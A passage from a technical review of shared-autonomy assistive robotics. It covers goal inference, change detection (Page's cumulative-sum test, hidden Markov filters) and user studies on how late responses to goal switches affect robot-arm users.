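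The recordings suggest one reason some participants preferred blending. These participants often pushed against the helper, and at least one would have done so even if the system had known the true goal, because the user disagreed with the route set by the hand-written cost function. That user was still faster with the helper than with blending. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a cost function for each user.

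### Feeding, and working side by side

In a second experiment, Javdani and colleagues tested 23 people on a feeding task in which the arm picked up food with a fork. They compared four control methods: unaided joystick control, predict-then-act blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. Blending provided help only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start. With hindsight optimization, people finished the whole task in an average of 18.5 seconds.

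This is the clearest evidence for the argument that a confident prediction can come too late to be useful. It doesn't show that blending is inherently slow, since a lower threshold would have started the help sooner, though with more wrong help. The paper also reports conflicting p-values for the difference in joystick input between blending and unaided control, 0.026 in the text and 0.004 in a table, though both are significant.

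The same method works when the robot has its own task. In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016), 28 people wrapped gifts while a robot worked in the same space. The robot's cost function depended on whether its next move would get in the person's way, averaged over the places the person might be reaching for. The robot collided with people less often than it did with predict-then-act, and people spent less time idle. Since the person and the robot moved separately, nobody had to give up control, so the complaint from the grasping study was unlikely to arise.

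### Layouts in which the average fails

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for situations in which hindsight optimization fails, choosing that method because they had found it robust. In their simulation, an arm had to reach one of two bottles. The simulated user steered along a straight line through five intermediate points, each shifted sideways by up to 5 centimetres. A search algorithm varied the bottle positions and the shifts. For each combination of bottle distance and input noise, it kept the case in which the arm took longest, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

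Predictably, the arm went to the wrong bottle when the bottles stood close together and the inputs were noisy. But even with an almost perfect user, it never reached the intended bottle when one stood directly behind the other as seen from the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failures to details of how the algorithm had been implemented, and reproduced some of them on a real arm with human input. Bottles lined up this way are also a hard case in principle, because every push towards the far bottle also fits the near one and the assistance towards both points the same way. The arm therefore moves towards the near bottle before anything has distinguished the two. A real user might steer around the near bottle, but the simulated user could not.

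### When the goal can switch

In the POMDP of Javdani and colleagues, each motion changes the hand's position but never the goal. To help a user who may change their mind, a designer could use a hidden Markov filter to compute the belief about the goal and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, had done this in a computer game where the player hunts ghosts in a maze and a computer-controlled dog helps corner them. The filter assumes that the player sticks with the same ghost 80% of the time and otherwise switches to another. The program works out in advance how valuable each move is for catching each ghost, and the dog makes the move with the highest average value, weighted by the belief. Twenty graduate students played five levels, once with this dog and once with a dog controlled by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In the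 first three levels, the computer's dog did about as well as the expert's. In the fourth, one path through the maze could lead to any of three ghosts, and the dog needed several turns to recognise the right one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the dog without the switching probability, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

This combination follows switches that have already happened, but it ignores future ones when it plans. The program computes the value of chasing each ghost as if the player would chase that ghost until the end. The consistent version lets the goal change inside the cost-to-go as well:

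V(x, g) = min_a [C_g(x, a) + Σ_g′ P(g′ | g) V(x′, g′)].

When the goal can change, the cost of pursuing A depends on the chance that the user will soon want B and on the cost of reaching B from wherever the hand is by then. The values for the different goals depend on one another, so a planner has to solve for them together. The equation follows from adding goal switches to the decision process, but neither Javdani and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues use or test it.

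The difference shows up when two routes to A are equally long. Suppose the hand moves one square at a time on a grid, at a cost of 1 per move. A is two squares to the right and two squares up, and B is four squares to the right, so both objects are four moves away. The hand can go right first, which also brings it closer to B, or up first.

| Moves made | Moves left to A, either route | Moves to B, going right first | Moves to B, going up first |
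|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the user wants A now, has a 10% chance of switching to B after each move, and keeps B once they have switched. We can find the expected number of remaining moves by working backwards. On the route that goes right first, one move remains after the third if the user still wants A. After the second move, the expected number is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.2. After the first it is 1 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.18, and at the start it is 1 + 0.9 × 3.18 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.16. The same calculation for the other route gives 4.88. A planner that assumes a fixed goal rates the two routes equally, because both reach A in 4 moves.

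In practice, a switching filter gives B some probability even when the user seems set on A, so the simpler combination also leans towards the route near B. With a belief of 90% in A and 10% in B, it rates that route 0.2 moves better, while the consistent version rates it 0.85 moves better. The helper weighs this advantage against the penalty for departing from the user's command, so a smaller advantage has less influence on what it does.

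An estimate that ignores future switches is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. If B is only three squares to the right, the expected cost of the route near B falls to 3.89, because a user who switches has less far to go. If each switch is obvious from the user's inputs, the true cost is then below the fixed-goal planner's estimate of 4. The consistent version is still a lower bound, but an optimistic one, because it assumes that the helper recognises every switch at the next step.

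Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how often users switch. If the chance of a switch is 0.5% per move, about one reach in 70 contains one, and the advantage of the route near B shrinks to about 0.04 moves. The computation is considerable because the cost-to-go is no longer a simple function of distance. Dividing a workspace of 1 metre by 1 metre by half a metre into one-centimetre cells gives 500,000 positions, so with four goals the planner needs two million values, even without accounting for the hand's orientation. It would have to recompute them whenever an object moved. A compromise that takes less computation would be to allow for only one future switch and add up the cost along the straight path to each goal, as in the example.

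### Help that never seeks information

The usual objection to this kind of approximation is that it never acts just to find out the goal. Suppose the helper midway between A and B could ask the user which object they want, and that asking counts as half a step. The answer could save up to three steps. But hindsight optimization assumes that the goal will be known at the next step anyway, so in its calculation asking adds half a step and saves nothing. The same is true of a small movement made to see how the user reacts.

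Javdani and colleagues accept this and argue that the approximation suits shared autonomy. The user steers throughout, so the robot gets evidence about the goal without having to seek it. In other domains where information is easy to get, the approximation had performed about as well as methods that seek it out. The researchers also expect that users would be frustrated if the robot kept questioning them, or worked against them to see what they would do.

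This reply is weak because it assumes constant input. In pilot tests of the same algorithm, Fontaine and Nikolaidis saw that people's inputs spiked when they wanted to correct the robot and faded when it took over. The participant who never pushed towards the objects did the same. Users steer less when the help is better, which leaves the system with less evidence when they change their minds. The system also assumes that users ignore its help when they choose their inputs, which these users clearly did not. Javdani and colleagues suggest modelling the user and the robot as players in a game, an idea that assistance games develop.

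The reply is also weaker for people with very limited interfaces, whose inputs often fit every goal.

### Choosing the control mode that reveals the goal

In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), the robot seeks information about the user's goal without moving the arm on its own. When the user presses a button to ask for help, the system switches the joystick to the control mode in which the user's next movement is likely to reveal the most about the goal.

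To find that mode, the system simulates a movement in each direction along each axis and predicts how the belief would change. It multiplies three features of the predicted belief: the probability of the leading goal, that goal's lead over the second, and the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals. It then adds a measure of how fast the probabilities would keep separating if the movement continued. A mode's score is the sum of the scores for its axes. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the belief is 1/2 for each. If moving sideways would shift the belief to 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.29. Moving forward would leave both at 1/2, so the product is zero. The system would choose the mode that includes sideways movement.

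Eight people tried this with a Kinova arm, using a two-axis joystick with five modes and a head array with seven. They reached for one of five objects, or poured from a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. Blending was active throughout, and the study compared changing modes only by hand with also being able to request the most informative mode.

With the head array, people pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could ask for a mode. With the joystick, they changed modes by hand less often, but the requests took as many presses as they saved. Completion times didn't differ. People succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the option to ask and 97.9% without it, and nearly all the failures came in the pouring task. Overall, they preferred having the option, but only half found it user-friendly.

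Several things may have hidden a larger benefit. The system took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, about as long as a manual change or longer. Participants also often asked for a mode and then left it immediately without moving, which gave the system no evidence. Gopinath and Argall think participants may not have understood how their movements could help the robot. The blending rule probably contributed too. With five objects, the helper started assisting at a belief of 24% and reached its full share at 28%, so a clearer belief beyond that brought no extra help. Its average share was 0.27 with the option and 0.25 without, and the difference was not significant.

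Their system estimates the goal with a filter that drifts back to equal probabilities whenever the user stops giving input. In 500 simulated trials in which the goal could change every five to eight steps, it identified the right goal 87.5% of the time, about the same as the kind of filter Jain and Argall use. Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor, which assumes one goal throughout, was right 59.2% of the time. Nobody in the user study had to change goals partway through a movement. Gopinath and Argall also did not test their mode selection together with hindsight optimization, but the two should be compatible, since mode selection determines which axes the user controls and hindsight optimization determines how the arm moves.

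## How quickly a switch is noticed

When a user turns from one object to another, the system keeps helping them towards the old one until it has enough evidence of the switch. Designers can shorten this detection delay by making the system react to weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms by mistaking slips for changes of mind. Statisticians first studied this trade-off for quality control in factories, where an inspector wants to stop a machine soon after it goes wrong, but not every time it makes one odd part.

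### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page published the classic method, the cumulative-sum test, in 1954. Suppose the system takes A to be the goal and checks each input o_t for signs of a switch to B. It computes how much the input favours B, adds the result to a running total W, and never lets the total fall below zero:

ℓ_t = log [P(o_t | B) / P(o_t | A)]

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

The system declares a switch when W reaches a threshold h. In the example with objects A and B, each push to the right adds log 2 (about 0.69) to W, and each push to the left subtracts the same amount.

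The floor at zero lets the test detect a switch quickly. While the user wants A, most pushes go left, so without a floor the total would keep falling, and after a switch the user would have to push right enough to reverse the whole drop. The filter with Δ = 0 has this problem, so it needs ten pushes to the right to undo ten to the left.

After the user switches to B, the speed at which the total climbs depends on the average value of ℓ, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, or the information per input. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), D largely determines the trade-off between delay and false alarms. For a user who slips on one push in three, D = (2/3) log 2 − (1/3) log 2 = 0.23.

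Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, put the trade-off into a formula. Let γ be the average number of inputs before a false alarm when the user never switches. Measure the delay in the worst case, over every moment at which the switch could happen and everything the user could have done before it. As γ grows, the shortest delay any test can achieve approaches

log γ / D,

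and Page's test achieves it. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Moustakides (1986) and Ritov (1990) with showing that Page's test is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. The formula has a simple reading. A threshold of h guarantees at least e^h inputs between false alarms on average, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes, so log γ is roughly the height the total has to climb and D is how far it climbs per input.

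The table gives exact averages for the A and B example, calculated from the test's rule for a user who slips on one push in three. A threshold of n pushes means h = n log 2.

| Threshold (net pushes to the right) | Average pushes before a false alarm | Average delay after a switch (pushes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 78 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 360 | 15 |
| 8 | 1,506 | 21 |
| 10 | 6,108 | 27 |

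Raising the threshold by one push roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds three pushes to the delay. The formula predicts the same increase, since log 2 / 0.23 ≈ 3. However, it overestimates the delay itself, giving 25 pushes instead of 15 for a false alarm every 360 pushes, because it ignores a constant that only becomes negligible when γ, the time between false alarms, is very large.

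At two pushes a second, a threshold of six pushes gives a false alarm every three minutes and a delay of 7.5 seconds, which is far too long for someone reaching for a cup. Steadier pushing would help much more than a better threshold could. If the user pushes the right way 88% of the time (β = 1 in the noisily rational model), a threshold of three pushes gives a false alarm about every five minutes and a delay of just under two seconds.

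The delay also depends on where the objects are. If Q is the cosine between the user's command and the direction of the goal, a push straight at B favours B over A by β(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two objects as seen from the hand. At 30 degrees this is a fifteenth of its value when the objects are on opposite sides. Having more objects also adds to the delay. With four candidate goals, the system needs three such totals, one for each goal the user might turn to, and false alarms become up to about three times as frequent. To bring them back down, the designer has to raise each threshold by log 3, so a user who slips on one push in three needs about five more pushes before the system notices the switch.

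### One stray push

Page's test assumes nothing about how often users switch. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe a version of the problem that Shiryaev solved in 1963, in which the change has the same probability at every step until it happens. The best rule is then to signal a change as soon as the probability that it has occurred passes a fixed level. A hidden Markov filter with a constant Δ makes the same assumption but also lets the user switch back.

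Choosing Δ therefore means choosing a point on the trade-off. The table starts after the user has pushed left towards A until the odds have levelled off. With Δ = 0 the odds never level off, so the last row starts after ten pushes.

| Δ | Odds of A to B | Odds after one push to the right | Pushes to the right before B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 250 | 9 |
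| 0 | 1,024 | 512 | 11 |

If the push to the right was a twitch, the filter with Δ = 0.1 overreacts, and the user gets much weaker help for several pushes. Under Jain and Argall's blending rule, the helper's share falls from 0.59 to 0.11, and the next push to the left brings it back only to 0.34.

With Δ = 0.1, B takes the lead after two slips in a row. This happens about every 12 pushes for a user who slips on one push in three, the same as for Page's test with a threshold of two, and about every 110 pushes for a user who slips on one in ten. If the second user changes goal only once in 500 pushes, the filter produces four or five false switches for every true one. The false switches are short, since a single push to the left puts A back in the lead, but by then the robot has almost stopped helping.

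Some of the systems described earlier also use a waiting period, which is two seconds in Huang and colleagues' assembly robot. This wait suppresses brief false alarms but delays every correct detection by two seconds.

### People watching, and people steering

Jain and Argall's two studies are the most direct test of these ideas on a robot arm. In them, 12 novices first watched recorded arm motions and then drove the arm themselves.

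The watchers were correct less of the time when the arm changed course. They switched their answers quickly, but gave comparatively more wrong ones. The share of time they were unsure stayed about the same, as it did for every algorithm. The change of goal led mainly to confident errors rather than the period of doubt we might have expected. Confident errors are worse for a user, because a system can hold back its help when it is unsure.

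The running example shows why. With Δ = 0.1, the filter's confidence drops for only one push after the switch below 0.3, the threshold below which Jain and Argall count a prediction as uncertain. The filter has high confidence in the wrong goal until that push and in the right goal afterward.

In the driving trials without help, the combined filter's advantage over the full-history predictor after a switch was significant on log-loss (p < 0.01) but not on the share of time each was correct. Jain and Argall also recorded when help would have started, defined as the first moment confidence in a correct prediction passed 0.3 and measured as a fraction of the trial. The memoryless predictor was significantly slower than the others (p < 0.001), and the full-history predictor was the earliest overall. Changing goals delayed the onset for every method except the full-history predictor, even though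 that method kept predicting the old goal after a switch. This may be because the first onset in a trial can come before the switch, while the user is still heading for the original goal, so a method that becomes confident early will score well however long it takes to recover.

Participants then repeated the trials with help, once with the distance-only filter and once with the combined one. Both filters cut completion time and the number of mode changes (p < 0.001 for both). Jain and Argall conclude that both filters recovered from a switch early enough to be useful. That is plausible, but the averages cover all the trials, most of which had no switch. Participants also did the trials without help first, so some of the gain could be practice. The full-history predictor was not used to provide help, so the effect of its slow recovery on performance is unknown.

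The delay could also be longer during shared control than in the unassisted trials, because the robot's own motion towards the old goal affects the filter's distance term.

*Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) presents the method again for a journal. Jain's dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), reports a larger study with 24 able-bodied participants and six people with motor impairments: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device. This time, Jain fitted the filter's β to each person on a training task.

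A change of goal raised the log-loss of every method (p < 0.001). After the change, the combined filter outperformed the full-history predictor for able-bodied users of both devices (p < 0.01) and for impaired users of the sip-and-puff device (p < 0.05). It also did better for impaired joystick users, but the difference was not significant, as might be expected with only three people. The full-history predictor failed to recover, particularly when there were more than two objects.

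Jain had expected the sip-and-puff device to make goals harder to infer, but for the impaired users, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick, perhaps because tremor or limited hand movement made the signal noisier. This fits the theory because, although a joystick offers more directions, the information per input depends on how reliably the user can produce them. Log-loss was also significantly lower when β was fitted to each person than when other participants' values were used (p < 0.001).

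### Keeping the berries and forgetting the blender

A hidden Markov filter discounts all old evidence at the same rate. That works for joystick pushes, but in a longer task some of what the person has done may still be useful for the new goal. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew can still use the vegetables. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such cases, in a setting where a person and a robot cook together.

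The person and the robot take turns, and each turn is one action, such as fetching an ingredient, pouring it into a dish or switching on an appliance. The person says each action aloud but never names the recipe. The robot has a list of all the recipes and a policy bank, a stored collection of many of the ways to cook them.

To detect a switch, the robot keeps up to three candidate sequences. Each is a selection of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe, and serves as a hypothesis about which actions still matter. When the person acts, the robot adds the new action to every candidate and checks each against the policy bank, which stores ways of cooking each recipe. A candidate is plausible if one of these contains all its actions, in any order. The robot infers a switch when no candidate is plausible, and otherwise assumes that the goal is unchanged.

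The robot then has to work out which past actions count towards the new recipe. It ranks them by generality, meaning how many policies in the bank contain them, and drops the least general first. This avoids trying every subset, which would take too long because the number of subsets doubles with each action. When the remaining actions and the newest one fit a recipe together, they become a new candidate.

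In the trial on a real robot, the person started making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. After the berries were on the counter and the blender was running, the person put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. By the rules above, the robot would drop the blender, which few recipes need, and keep the berries.

The robot also chooses its own actions to make the person's next ones informative. It prefers actions that would help the largest number of still plausible recipes. Since nobody can repeat an action, this uses up the steps that the recipes share and leaves the person with steps that only a few recipes need. Suppose three recipes are plausible, all three need yogurt, and only one needs oatmeal. If the robot fetches the yogurt, the person's next action is more likely to be something like fetching the oatmeal, which identifies the recipe.

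To plan this, the robot builds a tree of possible turns for each candidate sequence. It looks three turns ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each turn, which makes up to 3 × 5³ = 375 branches. It adds up the counts only at its own turns, because including the person's turns would favour branches in which the person takes the uninformative actions. If the same branch appears in several trees, the robot sums its scores. It then performs the first action of the best branch and plans again after the person responds.

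Hindsight optimization never acts to gain information, but in this kitchen the most broadly useful action also tends to make the person's next move revealing. In terms of Lorden's formula, this shortens the delay by raising the information per input instead of accepting more false alarms. A robot arm has less opportunity to do this. It can take over the motion that every candidate goal requires, as hindsight optimization does when two objects lie ahead, but the user still has to push sideways to show which one they want.

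The detection step finds a switch only when the person's actions contradict every candidate, so the delay lasts as long as the old and new recipes share steps. It has no threshold or probability to adjust. A slip can also cause a false detection, since one mistaken action that fits no candidate looks like a switch. Ghose and colleagues tested for this by simulating a person who errs on 10% of steps.

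Their simulation paired each of 30 recipes with each of the other 29 as the second goal, giving 870 pairs, and ran each pair three times. The recipes were for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits, and a trial without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average. One simulated person kept to a single recipe, a second switched once at a random point and otherwise acted perfectly, and a third switched once and also made mistakes. The third made between one and two mistakes per trial on average, over about 14 actions.

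After a switch, the method found the right recipe sooner than an adapted version of Jain and Argall's filter. It also stopped making wrong guesses earlier and needed fewer extra steps. These results held with and without mistakes. When the person kept to one recipe, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, roughly halfway through. Two other methods, which assume a fixed goal and steer the person towards revealing it, did worse after switches.

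The systems compared differ both in how they track goals and in how their robots act. The adapted filter's robot chooses the action most similar to the person's last one. A filter with the other system's active robot might close much of the gap, and Ghose and colleagues say that Bayesian inference isn't fundamentally limited to passive observation. The simulated people also cooked only recipes on the robot's list, switched at most once, and never waited or repeated an action.

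The real-robot trial adds little evidence. One of the researchers played the person, only one pair of recipes was tested, and the robot was scored as correct if the right recipe was among its top three guesses. Their method detected the switch quickly, while the filter did so only at the last step. The trial does show that the method runs on hardware, with 2 to 5 seconds of computing per robot action.

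### Two hundred and ten switches to one goal

A system can also look for a switch in the operator's motion itself, without comparing goals. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (Bowman and Zhang, 2025) models this motion as a steady drift towards a goal, plus continuous jitter and occasional sudden jumps. The method estimates the size and rate of the jumps by raising the displacements between camera frames to high powers, which makes the large movements dominate. It flags the most extreme jumps as outliers and treats them as signs that the operator has changed goals. SINDy is the step that fits simple equations to the motion.

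Bowman and Zhang applied this to 600 recorded hand movements by 25 operators, who controlled a robot without touching anything while a camera tracked their hands 20 times a second. In 360 recordings the operator reached for a single goal, and in the other 240 they picked something up and placed it elsewhere. The table shows the geometric mean of the counts per recording for three ways of estimating the goal.

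| Method | Goal switches, one goal | Goal switches, two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest known goal | none | 11.8 |
| Detection mode | none | 28.8 |
| Discovery mode | 209.9 | 474.4 |

Discovery mode counted about 210 goal changes in a task that had one goal. This count seems to measure how often the estimate of the goal moved, and Bowman and Zhang attribute the high figures to continuous adaptation. The estimate is a point that moves continuously, following the hand while it moves, settling on it when it stops, and leaping further when the method flags a jump. One of the single-goal recordings lasted 14 seconds, or 280 frames. In a recording of that length, 210 switches would mean a change in three frames out of four.

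The zeros also need careful interpretation, because detection mode and the nearest-goal rule both set their estimate to the nearest known goal and can't register a switch when only one goal is known. The two-goal recordings are a better test. A pick-and-place task requires one switch, from the object to its destination, so counts of 12 and 29 switches suggest about 11 and 28 false alarms. These are estimates, because operators may have hesitated or gone back, and the recordings don't include the times of real switches.

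The jumps give clearer evidence of over-detection. Recordings with one goal contained 10.5 jumps on average, none of which can have been a switch to another known goal. Recordings with two goals contained 16.6. Bowman and Zhang take this difference as support for linking jumps to switches, but the two-goal recordings were longer and would probably contain more jumps anyway. Bowman and Zhang suggest that jumps might instead signal confusion or frustration, and they leave controlling a robot with their estimates for future work.

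### Measuring the delay

These studies can't be compared directly because each measures something different. The running example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the user pushes left ten times for A and then right twenty times for B, without slips, and the helper starts when confidence passes 0.3.

| Measure | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First correct guess after the switch | 2nd push | 11th push |
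| Last wrong guess, as a share of the trial | 37% | 63% |
| Average log-loss | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| First onset of help in the trial | 1st push | 1st push |
| First onset of help towards B | 3rd push after the switch | 11th push after the switch |

Jain and Argall measure the first onset of assistance in the trial. This doesn't distinguish the two filters, because assistance towards A starts after the first push, long before the switch.

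The timing of the last wrong guess, one of Ghose and colleagues' measures, does reflect the difference, but it is expressed as a percentage of the trial, so it depends on the trial's length. If the user pushed right 50 times instead of 20, the figure for Δ = 0.1 would fall from 37% to 18%, even though the delay would be the same.

Log-loss is useful for comparing filters on the same recordings, but it can't be converted into a detection delay. A predictor that always gave both objects 50% would score 0.69, better than the filter with Δ = 0, but would never detect a switch or provide any help.

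The time to the first correct guess after a switch is the measure closest to what detection theory calls delay. That guess can be right by luck, as Ghose and colleagues point out, and this is more likely with two objects than with 30 recipes. An estimate that constantly jumps between goals would look very fast by this measure. The measure also doesn't account for whether the system is confident enough to act. In the example, B becomes the most likely goal at the second push, but the user gets help only at the third.

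The best of these measures for comparing systems in seconds would be the time from the switch to the first help towards the new goal, counted only if the help then continues. It needs to be reported with the number of false switches per minute in trials where the user keeps to one goal, because any system can shorten its delay by making more false switches. At two pushes a second, the filter with Δ = 0.1 would score 1.5 seconds and the filter with Δ = 0 would score 5.5 seconds.

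Jain and Argall had the data to report this, because their participants pressed a button when they changed goal. Since they averaged joystick input over two seconds, the delay after a full reversal would have been at least about a second. Ghose and colleagues count delay in turns, which have no fixed length in seconds in the simulation. Even a button press only roughly marks when a person changes their mind, since they have to press it while steering. A half-second error would be a third of the 1.5-second delay in the example.

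## What a late response costs the user

Until the system detects a goal switch, blending can slow the hand down, stop it or send it the wrong way. The user makes less progress, works harder and may feel less in control.

### Pushing against the helper

Suppose objects A and B are on opposite sides of the hand, and the helper pulls towards A as fast as the user pushes towards B. If the helper's share is α, the hand moves towards B at

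(1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α

times the speed the user commands. At α = 0.5 it stands still. At α = 0.7, the most that Jain and Argall's rule allows, it moves towards A at 40% of the commanded speed.

The table shows the case of the user who pushes left ten times for A and then right for B. The system updates its belief before it executes each push. Movement and position are measured in units of the distance the hand moves in one unaided push, and position 0 is where the hand was when the user changed their mind.

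| Push to the right | Helper's share α, Δ = 0 | Movement towards B, Δ = 0 | Position, Δ = 0 | Movement towards B, Δ = 0.1 | Position, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 4.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −2.47 | 1.00 | 6.78 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −2.17 | 1.00 | 7.78 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.92 | −1.25 | 1.00 | 8.78 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 9.78 |
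| 11 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 10.78 |

With Δ = 0, the hand moves away from B for the first seven pushes and gets back to its starting point only during the eleventh. The user loses about ten pushes' worth of travel, or five seconds at two pushes a second. If A was less than two and a half pushes away, the hand runs into it. With Δ = 0.1, α falls from 0.59 to 0.11 at the first push to the right, and the hand never moves away from B. This depends on the system updating its belief before it moves the arm. If it moved the arm first, α would still be 0.59 at the first push, and the hand would move away from B at 18% of the commanded speed.

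In exchange, the filter with Δ = 0.1 gives weaker help while the goal stays the same, because α levels off at 0.59 instead of 0.70. If the user pushes 30 degrees off course, the hand moves 12 degrees off course instead of 9. The difference is larger when a user who still wants A accidentally pushes right. With Δ = 0.1, the hand moves 0.78 of a push the wrong way, while with Δ = 0 the helper overrides the slip and the hand keeps moving towards A.

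Objects are rarely on exactly opposite sides of the hand. If θ is the angle between them, a full-speed push straight at B moves the hand toward B by (1 − α) + α cos θ. At α = 0.7, the hand moves away from B only if the objects are more than about 115 degrees apart. Each push falls short of an unaided one by α(1 − cos θ), which is small when the objects are close together. But if Q is the cosine, the evidence in each push is also proportional to 1 − cos θ. With Δ = 0, the system therefore needs proportionally more pushes to detect the switch, and the total loss is roughly the same for any angle. This assumes that the angle doesn't change as the hand moves.

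A late response is worse for users who can't push hard. If the user pushes toward the new goal at half speed while the helper pulls toward the old one at full speed, the hand reverses once α, the helper's share of control, passes 1/3. If both act at full speed, it reverses once α passes 1/2. Under Jain and Argall's rule with two goals, α reaches 1/3 when the robot's belief in the old goal is 79%, and 1/2 when it is 86%.

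### A target that jumps during the movement

In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of a late response, with a monkey steering a virtual robot through a brain implant. Their model learns from recorded movements to predict several likely ways a path could continue. It combines this prediction with the user's current command by Bayes' rule, giving the command less weight when the prediction is more certain, and chooses a motion that avoids collisions.

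The monkey saw one target on a screen. When the robot had covered 40 to 60% of the distance, the target jumped to another position, which the monkey could also see. Over 10 sessions, the researchers randomly mixed trials with and without help. They included catch trials in which the target didn't move, so the monkey wouldn't always expect a jump. A trial failed if it took more than 10 seconds.

Averaged over all target positions, the monkey reached the target in 67.4% of 891 trials with help and 79.7% of 895 trials without it. The 15.4% drop that Song and colleagues report is the relative decrease; the difference is 12.3 percentage points. The monkey failed in about one in three trials with help and one in five without it. With this many trials, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the trials came from one animal.

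The outcome depended on how soon the monkey responded. In the successful examples that Song and colleagues show, the monkey turned quickly and the system followed. In the failures, the monkey turned at the last moment, when confidence in the old target was already high and the system overrode the monkey's commands. The filter with Δ = 0 has the same weakness. If the user in the A and B example changed goal after three pushes instead of ten, the hand would slow down but never reverse.

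Help had been useful in similar tasks with a stationary target and an obstacle in the way. With a fixed obstacle, two monkeys succeeded in 71.5% of trials with help and 42.0% without it. When the obstacle appeared mid-movement, the monkey from the target-jump test succeeded in 79.4% of trials with help and 57.1% without it. Much of that gain came from steering around the obstacle, so the help may have been less useful when the target jumped. The researchers excluded from the analysis the catch trials, which would have shown how useful the help was when the target didn't move.

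The training data may also explain the failures. Song and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 2,225 successful movements by the two monkeys, in tasks where the target stayed in place. Such training does little to prepare a model for a turn towards another goal halfway through a movement, so the model behaves much like a filter with a very small Δ, although nobody chose that value. The researchers suggest comparing how often goals change in real use and in the training data.

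The same failure occurred in trials where the goal never changed, because the system can't distinguish a late steering correction from a late change of goal. In some obstacle trials, the monkey first steered towards a wrong position and corrected itself only when it was close. By then the system already had high confidence in the wrong position, and the robot got stuck there.

### Effort, extra mode changes and loss of control

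A robot arm may have turned its hand to suit object A while the user was controlling only the hand's position. If the user then switches to object B, the hand is at the wrong angle as well as in the wrong place. The user has to change to wrist mode, turn the hand and change back, and each mode change took one to three seconds in Herlant and colleagues' tests. Turning the hand may also be consistent with reaching for either object, which delays the evidence the robot needs to stop helping with A.

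Song and colleagues measured how much effort users spend dealing with wrong guesses in a separate study with 26 novices. Participants used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to one of several possible goals. They did this without help, with Robot Trajectron V2, and with a baseline that combined hindsight optimization with a push away from obstacles.

The baseline sometimes dragged the robot towards the wrong goal. When another candidate goal lay on the way to the true one, the baseline could hold the robot there while the user tried to leave. Participants needed more key presses and more time with the baseline than with Robot Trajectron V2, and sometimes paused to work out what the robot was doing. They also felt less in control than with no help, and reported more mental demand and effort. Nineteen participants preferred Robot Trajectron V2 and one preferred the baseline.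 However, the researchers had built the baseline themselves, and three participants thought they might have preferred it with more practice. Robot Trajectron V2 also overrode users at times, and 2.7% of its trials were not finished.

Help can reduce a user's feeling of control even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm to an object with α fixed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without knowing the value. The robot's assistance always headed for the right object. As α increased, the robot's hand took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control.

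Collier and colleagues explain this with the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people compare the result they expect from an action with the actual result and feel less agency when the two differ noticeably. They propose that a robot could monitor the angle between the user's command and the executed motion during use. In the A and B example with Δ = 0, this angle is 180 degrees for each of the seven pushes that send the hand backwards. Help towards the old goal should therefore harm the sense of agency more than the correct help in their study did. But the angle doesn't capture loss of speed. It is zero at the eighth push, when the hand moves the right way at only 30% of the commanded speed.

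Their participants could usually tell two values of α apart if they differed by 0.2 or more. They were comparing whole trials, but a user would probably also notice a sudden drop from 0.59 to 0.11. A user who slips may therefore feel the help disappear, even though the hand never reverses.

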